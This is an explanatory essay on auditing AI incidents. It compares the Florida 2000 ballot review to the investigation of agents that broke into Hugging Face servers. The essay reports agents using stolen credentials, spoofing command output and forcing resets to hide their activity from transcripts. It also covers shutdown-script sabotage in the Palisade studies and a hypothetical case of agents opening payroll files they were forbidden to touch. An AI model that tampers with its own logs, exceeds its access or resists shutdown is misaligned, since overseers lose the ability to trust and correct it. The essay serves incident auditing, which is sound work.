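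| The environment | It includes files, websites and other agents | Hugging Face revoked the stolen credentials, and hundreds of agents were working together |
| The settings | They include how long the model may reason and which safeguards are on | Agents with more time to reason were more likely to use the message board |

Wijk and colleagues could not query the main model, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. The company had encrypted the model rather than destroyed it, so investigators could still run these experiments if OpenAI restored access. They would also need a convincing copy of Hugging Face's systems, since they could not let the agents attack the real ones again. Keeping such a model inaccessible makes sense for safety, but it leaves the dispute about motives dependent on transcripts.

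After the incident, OpenAI ran a related experiment measuring how often a model compromised infrastructure it was not supposed to touch during ExploitGym tests. The rate could fall more than 100-fold when OpenAI used the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives) and the harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) from its public products. This is encouraging, but OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. Because it changed the instructions and the harness at the same time, either one alone might account for the whole improvement. To separate their effects, OpenAI would need to test each change on its own as well as both together. Finding out what can prevent the behaviour also doesn't establish what the agents wanted in July.

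### Why one re-run is not enough

A model usually produces text by choosing at random among likely continuations, so the same starting point can lead to different actions. One early choice can change what an agent does for hours. When many agents interact, small differences in timing can have the same effect.

If a model misbehaves in 7% of runs, a single re-run will show no misbehaviour 93% of the time, and investigators would need 42 re-runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A re-run without misbehaviour therefore does not rule out misbehaviour in the original run. A re-run with misbehaviour shows only that the model can behave that way in that situation, so neither result can replace a lost transcript of the original run.

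Even a large experiment cannot fully explain one past run. Suppose 30 of 100 agents join an attack when they can see other agents' messages, and 10 of 100 join when they can't. If the messages never discourage an agent that would have joined anyway, they account for about 20 of the 30 cases. But investigators cannot tell which 20, so for any one of the 30 agents, they can say only that there is about a two-in-three chance it joined because of the messages.

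Investigators can get closer to a particular run by restarting it partway through. They load the transcript up to the moment before the agent joined, delete the line about its peers, and generate 100 continuations to compare with 100 that keep the line. If the agent joins just as often without the line, the line probably did little to cause the decision. The test may miss an effect if the model quickly writes the same thought again. It also gives only probabilities for what the agent would do from that point, not a replay of what it did.

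### The dispute over shutdown resistance

A disagreement in 2025 shows how much a re-run can add. Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of simple maths problems and control of a computer. After the third problem, a message warned that asking for the next one would shut the computer down. The model could allow the shutdown or interfere with the script that would carry it out.

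In Palisade's tests, OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs when it had no instruction about shutdown. When Palisade told the models to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged the script in 7 of 100 runs, codex-mini in 12 and o4-mini in 1. Many people saw this as a sign that the models wanted to survive. Palisade suggested instead that training may have rewarded the models more for getting around obstacles than for following instructions.

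Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind examined the same set-up in *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (July 2025). They read the reasoning of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and found that it treated finishing the problems as its main job. The instructions required models to solve every problem and also to allow a shutdown that would prevent this, but didn't specify which took priority. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda rewrote the instructions to make clear that allowing the shutdown came first, the sabotage disappeared in Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3 and o4-mini. They concluded that confusion about priorities explained the sabotage better than self-preservation did.

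Palisade replied with a much larger set of experiments. In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (September 2025), Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish varied how clearly and strongly they told models to allow the shutdown. This affected the results, but some models still interfered in up to 97% of runs despite an explicit instruction not to. A later version of the paper covers 13 models and more than 100,000 runs. Models were also less likely to obey when the instruction was in the system prompt instead of the user's message. This is hard to explain by ambiguity alone, because developers generally train models to give the system prompt more authority.

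The two sets of findings are compatible. Rajamanoharan and Nanda have good evidence that unclear priorities caused most or all of the sabotage in the models they tested, and Palisade has good evidence that clearer instructions do not stop it in every model. Even if a model showed no sabotage in 100 runs, its true rate could still be about 3%. These models are now old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones.

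Neither result shows whether any of the models wanted to survive. A clear instruction could override a weak preference for staying on, so a model that obeys may still have that preference. A model that sabotages the script in 97% of runs may care only about the remaining problems. Palisade found that wording that evoked self-preservation affected how often models resisted, but such wording may also have prompted them to act out a familiar story about AI. A more direct test would be to announce the shutdown after the model had finished every problem. If the model still sabotaged the script, unfinished work could not be the reason.

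## Does the lesson of Florida carry over to AI incidents?

The case for applying Florida's lesson to AI has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A later analysis of records answers a question only relative to a definition and a set of records. In Florida, these were the counting rule and the set of ballots.
2. The analysis settles the question only if the answer survives reasonable changes to the definition, the records and the reviewers.
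3. The records of AI incidents are also partial, and people can reasonably define misbehaviour in several ways.
4. Retrospective audits of AI incidents can therefore settle some questions and not others.

The conclusion is right, but it leaves open which questions an audit can settle. That depends mostly on the kind of claim the auditor makes.

### Which claims depend on the definition and the records

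Even simple facts depend on definitions, but the choice of definition often makes no difference. OpenAI's agents used stolen credentials and ran commands on Hugging Face's servers, and any sensible definition of a break-in covers that. Florida was unusual because the certified margin was only about one vote in 11,000, so small changes in the rules could reverse the result. Most questions about AI incidents are not nearly that close.

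The effect of missing records also varies, as the Hugging Face findings show.

| Kind of claim | Example | What missing transcripts could do |
|---|---|---|
| Something happened | Some agents falsified entries in their transcripts | Add cases, but not remove the known ones |
| Something never happened | No agent alerted a human | Disprove the claim with a single case |
| A rate | About 7% of transcripts contain falsified entries | Raise or lower it |
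| A comparison | More agents mainly wanted to learn about the scorer than to find solutions | Reverse it if the two groups are close in size |

Answering "Who won Florida?" meant comparing two nearly equal totals, so a small change in either could reverse the answer. A claim that something happened is much safer, because one authentic record is enough to establish it. The claim can still fail if the record is false or if another record changes its meaning. For example, an email that nobody collected might show that a manager had approved the recorded action.

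### What it takes for an answer to survive

A definition should count as reasonable only if somebody has a practical use for it, for example because it appears in a law, a company policy or the user's instructions. Without this limit, no audit could settle anything, because someone could always insist that only a human can commit a break-in. The newspapers' counting rules mostly met this test, since candidates had argued for them or officials had used them. If one rule was in force before the event, the result under that rule can settle the matter even when other rules would produce a different result, as in Minnesota's Senate recount.

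The number of definitions that favour an answer doesn't show how likely that answer is to be right. Bush and Gore each won 12 of the 24 combinations of rules that Elhauge counted, but that doesn't mean each had a 50% chance of being the real winner. Adding another punch-card rule would change the tally of combinations even though the ballots stayed the same.

An answer can also be the same under every variation and still be wrong if all the variations share an error, such as a blind spot in the one model that reads every transcript. The premise should therefore also require at least one reviewer or source of records that is likely to make different mistakes from the rest.

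### Different investigators, different records

How much is missing from the records depends on who is investigating. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) illustrates this with an invented case. A financial advice firm uses another company's model as an assistant. Over several weeks the assistant steers clients towards a fraudulent product, then makes an unauthorised transaction.

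The firm has the logs, the prompts and the documents the assistant consulted. It can show that a suspicious document does not reproduce the behaviour on its own. The model's developer also has the training data, and traces the behaviour to corrupted examples in it. The regulator has only the assistant's outputs and whatever the firm hands over. By the time the regulator investigates, the developer has updated the model, so the regulator can't tell whether the fault lay in the model or in what it had read. Dehghantanha and Homayoun assign medium confidence to the firm's conclusion, high confidence to the developer's and low confidence to the regulator's.

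These ratings are based on access and don't account for incentives. The developer can see the most, but it also has a strong interest in the answer. If the developer had blamed the firm's set-up instead, the regulator would have had little way to check.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun also point out that the evidence which best explains an incident, such as training data, is often the hardest for the victim to reach. Evidence closer to the event, such as the exact text the model was reading, may disappear within seconds unless someone was already recording it. They want developers to provide a verifiable, timestamped record of which model version and settings produced each output, so that a regulator could at least tell whether it was testing the right model.

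### How logs differ from ballots

Some differences between ballots and AI records make an auditor's work easier, and others make it harder.

| Feature | Florida's ballots | AI incident records | Effect on the AI auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | The margin was 537 votes out of almost six million | Many questions have one-sided answers | Helps |
| Identity | The secret ballot hides who cast each vote | Transcripts link actions to an agent, often with its stated reasons | Helps |
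| Repetition | Nobody can hold the same election again | Investigators can sometimes re-run the model | Helps, if the model and its surroundings survive |
| Size of the set | County reports gave an expected number of ballots | Nobody may know which logs should exist | Hurts |
| Alteration | People could damage or swap ballots | People can alter logs, and so can some agents | Hurts |
| Access | State law let the public inspect the ballots | Companies hold most of the records | Hurts |

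NORC could tell how many ballots were missing because it knew to expect about 176,000, but an AI auditor often doesn't know how many records should exist. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that organisations using a model may be unable to monitor everything users give it, and that agents' memory systems may not let investigators trace what happened. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on reporting security incidents involving agents, warns that malicious text may be in an agent's input only briefly and leave no trace.

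Deliberate alteration of the record is a bigger difference from Florida. Rough handling could dislodge a chad from a punch card, but an AI agent can falsify its own transcript. Some Hugging Face agents broke out of the isolated environments they ran in and replaced part of the system that carried out their commands, so that an agent could appear to run one command while running another. In one test, the transcript shows an agent telling the computer to print "REAL", but the recorded output is "SPOOFTEST". Other agents tried to force their environments to reset, which would have wiped recent activity from their transcripts. Wijk and colleagues found no sign that any of these attempts succeeded during the period they examined.

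The agents also had a partial remedy for forged messages. On 13 July, agents published cryptographic keys under 19 names on the message board, which let readers check whether a signed message came from the holder of the key. But by the end of that day they had signed only 429 messages, less than 1% of the total. Investigators had to work out who wrote the rest from transcripts that agents might have altered.

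For a question like "Did agents break in?", the answer is usually clear enough to outweigh all these problems. Unknown and altered logs weaken a claim that something never happened much more. For questions about motive, re-runs are an advantage over Florida, but the company usually decides whether anyone can do them.

### An invented incident

Suppose an accounting firm runs 200 agents overnight to match invoices with payments. Half use an older model and half use a newer one. Agents may open the firm's payroll files only if a manager approves, and no manager approved anything that night. The next morning an employee finds salary data in a shared folder.

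Transcripts survive for 190 of the 200 agents. The ten missing transcripts all belong to agents on the older model. The payroll database has its own log, which covers all 200 but records only which files the agents opened and which attempts the database blocked.

In each cell below, the first number is how many agents on the older model broke the rule, and the second is how many on the newer model did.

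| Definition of breaking the rule | 30 transcripts flagged by a monitor | All 190 surviving transcripts | Transcripts and database log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened a payroll file | 4 and 7 | 5 and 8 | 9 and 8 |
| Opened one or tried to | 6 and 9 | 9 and 11 | 14 and 11 |
| Opened one, tried to or wrote a plan to | 9 and 10 | 17 and 14 | 22 and 14 |

The firm might want to draw three conclusions from this.

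| Conclusion | Holds in every cell? | Settled? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents on both models broke the rule | **Yes** | Yes |
| More agents on the newer model broke the rule | No, only in five of nine | No |
| Fewer than a fifth of the 200 agents broke the rule | **Yes** | Only if plans don't count |

The first conclusion is safe because even the strictest definition, applied to the smallest set of records, gives four cases on the older model and seven on the newer one. Adding records can't remove those cases. To overturn the conclusion, someone would have to show that every case on one of the models was a mistake.

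The comparison between the models is the firm's equivalent of "Who won?". The newer model looks worse in the flagged transcripts, but the older one looks worse under every definition once the database log is included. Five of the older model's ten agents with missing transcripts had opened a payroll file or tried to, compared with nine of its other 90. A gap that large is also a good reason to find out who or what deleted the transcripts.

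A different reviewer could also change which model looks worse. In the surviving transcripts, eight agents on the older model count only because they wrote a plan. If a second reviewer dismissed five of those plans as passing remarks and accepted all of the newer model's, the older model's total would fall from 17 to 12, and the newer model, with 14, would look worse in that cell.

The last conclusion holds in every cell but is still uncertain under the loosest definition. The highest total is 36 agents, or 18%. That total leaves out five of the agents with missing transcripts, and the database log can't show whether they wrote plans. If all five had, the total would be 41, or 20.5%. Every cell has the same gap, so comparing the cells can't reveal it.

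None of this establishes why the agents opened the files. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that a bad action is not enough to conclude that a model is misaligned, because the model may have acted for benign reasons. The post adds that researchers who have looked closely at worrying behaviour have largely found benign explanations. An agent at the accounting firm might have needed an employee's bank details to match a payment and never seen the rule about payroll.

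### Describing, defining and reviewing

The best idea to borrow from Florida is to describe the evidence before judging it. For each of the firm's agents, a reviewer could note which files it opened, whether the payroll rule was in its input at the time, what it wrote about the rule, and what it told the firm afterwards. Anyone could then apply any of the three definitions to the same notes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* recommends describing the whole sequence of events that led to an incident, including how freely the agent could act without human approval. The paper says that saving the agent's input is even more important than saving its written reasoning.

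Reviewers should also keep different kinds of misbehaviour separate. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) rates incidents on overreach, which is how far an agent knowingly went beyond what the user wanted, and on deceptiveness, which is what it did to avoid detection. An agent that opened the payroll files and reported doing so would rate higher on overreach than on deceptiveness. But deciding that an agent acted "knowingly" is already a judgement, so reviewers should write their notes before they score anything.

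Describing all the evidence is harder with transcripts than with punch cards. NORC's reviewers had ten presidential positions to describe, whereas a transcript can contain millions of words, too many for anyone to describe in full. Wijk and colleagues had to search for particular behaviours instead. They developed eight of their twelve searches during the second visit and added the other four during the third. They added one of those four to find tampering with transcripts, because an earlier search for deception had missed the falsified entries. If they had refused to add searches after seeing the data, they would have left out one of their main findings.

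Investigators can get most of the benefit of fixed definitions without giving up this flexibility. They could explore a random fifth of the transcripts, write their definitions, then count cases only in the other four-fifths. If they later need another definition, they can add it and say when they did. The two groups of transcripts are not fully independent, because agents that share a message board influence one another, but splitting them still makes it harder for investigators to choose a definition based on the total it gives.

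Using several reviewers helps most where they are likely to disagree. NORC used three reviewers for faint marks and usually one for overvotes. An AI audit could similarly have one model read every transcript and have people or another company's model check the doubtful cases. They should also check a random sample of the transcripts in which the first model found nothing.

### Publishing codes and protecting the records

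According to Keating, the consortium released its data so that others could repeat its analysis or do their own. Later work on the public file produced much of what people now know about disagreement between reviewers and about lost overvotes. A similar file for the Hugging Face attack could have one row for each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, with the reviewers' codes but not the text. Readers could then see how many agents joined the attack under a stricter definition.

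To measure completeness, auditors need a list that does not come from the transcripts. The software that starts agents could keep a numbered list of every session, so a missing transcript would leave a gap. Auditors could then check the transcripts against an outside organisation's logs to look for actions missing from them.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) proposes a way to detect later changes to records. A computer calculates a short fingerprint, called a hash, from each record and stores the hash outside the system. If anyone changes even one character of the record, it no longer matches its hash. In the paper's example, agents find an unsafe setting on a company's servers and correct it after a human approves. The system hashes the original finding, the message between agents, the recommendation, the approval, the command and the result. An auditor could then check whether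 anyone had edited these records and whether the approval came before the command.

The example is hypothetical. A fingerprint also can't restore a lost record or show that a record was true in the first place. The Hugging Face agents' trick falsified output before it reached the transcript, so a fingerprint taken afterwards would have matched the false version. To catch that, a company needs a second record from a part of the system that the agent can't reach, such as the machine outside its isolated environment.

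Someone also has to be responsible for keeping these records. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build logging that captures inputs, actions, outputs and reasoning, including plans that an agent rejected. Organisations that use agents should protect the logs against tampering, and whoever coordinates several agents should keep their records consistent with one another. This division is sensible, but it works best for channels people know about. Nobody planned for agents to exchange messages through a store for software packages, and the messages survived only because the store happened to keep them.

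### METR's proposal

In July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, METR proposed that AI companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead these investigations or at least review them closely.

The investigators would first establish which models and safeguards were involved, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether the agents deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, including whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, and assess whether the company's planned fixes would deal with it.

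The August inquiry into the attack addressed seven questions. Six were close to ones that METR had proposed, and OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the ExploitGym test had contributed to the behaviour. The inquiry did not cover whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have gone further, or how training had produced the behaviour. More transcripts from the same week would have done little to answer these three questions. Answering them requires records of other incidents, re-runs and access to training data.

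As The Decoder describes it, METR's proposal mainly covers which questions to ask and what access investigators need. Judging by Florida, it should also require investigators to measure how complete their evidence is. Even with full access to the first 285 transcripts in the Hugging Face inquiry, the investigators could have got the rates badly wrong, because most of the relevant activity was missing from those transcripts.

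METR also suggests that narrower inquiries could come first, so the public learns the basic facts sooner. That would be useful, but a quick inquiry should mostly stick to what happened. Under the lenient rule, the Miami Herald and USA Today had Bush ahead in their April 2001 results, which covered undervotes, and Gore ahead in their May results, which covered all ballots. An early report on an AI incident can safely say that agents broke into a server. It should wait to give rates, assign motives or claim that something never happened until investigators know how much of the record they have.

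### Cost, privacy and trade secrets

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 of computing credit, somewhat less than each of the Florida reviews cost. That is not much for an attack involving hundreds of agents, although it excludes the investigators' salaries and OpenAI's staff time. At the same rate, investigating all 44 incidents in METR's catalogue would cost about $17.6 million. Most of these incidents are probably much simpler, and METR reserves deep investigations for the worst cases.

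Storage is a more general cost, because nobody knows in advance which transcripts will matter. Ezell and colleagues suggest that companies keep complete logs for an initial period and extend it if an investigation becomes necessary. They also suggest keeping logs longer for riskier work by agents, such as making purchases or helping with financial decisions. This seems a reasonable compromise, but the initial period has to be long enough for someone to notice the harm.

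Privacy is a stronger objection than it was in Florida. Ballots carry no names, so officials could hold them up in front of journalists. Chats and agents' logs may contain medical details, passwords or private messages. Removing names is often not enough. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* cites research in which attackers recovered sensitive information from supposedly anonymous data. Publishing only the reviewers' codes would reduce the risk, but very small groups can still expose individuals, as Baker County's single overseas ballot did. Auditors should therefore combine small categories before publishing anything, and let outside researchers read the full transcripts only on a secure site.

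Trade secrets are harder to deal with, because the company that wants to protect them may also want to avoid embarrassment. Codes such as "opened a payroll file" reveal almost nothing about how a model works. But OpenAI redacted the investigators' method for working out how long resets of the agents' environments lasted, which one estimate of completeness relied on. An outside reviewer who can see everything could state whether each redaction affects the conclusions, and the company should not be able to veto that statement.

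A regulator could do this job, though Ezell and colleagues warn that regulators may lack the technical expertise. They also point out that uncertainty about legal liability can discourage companies from documenting incidents. Under voluntary rules, a company that keeps thorough records may give its critics and opponents in court more evidence than one that deletes everything after 30 days. A legal duty to keep records would remove much of the advantage of deleting them, even if most stayed confidential.
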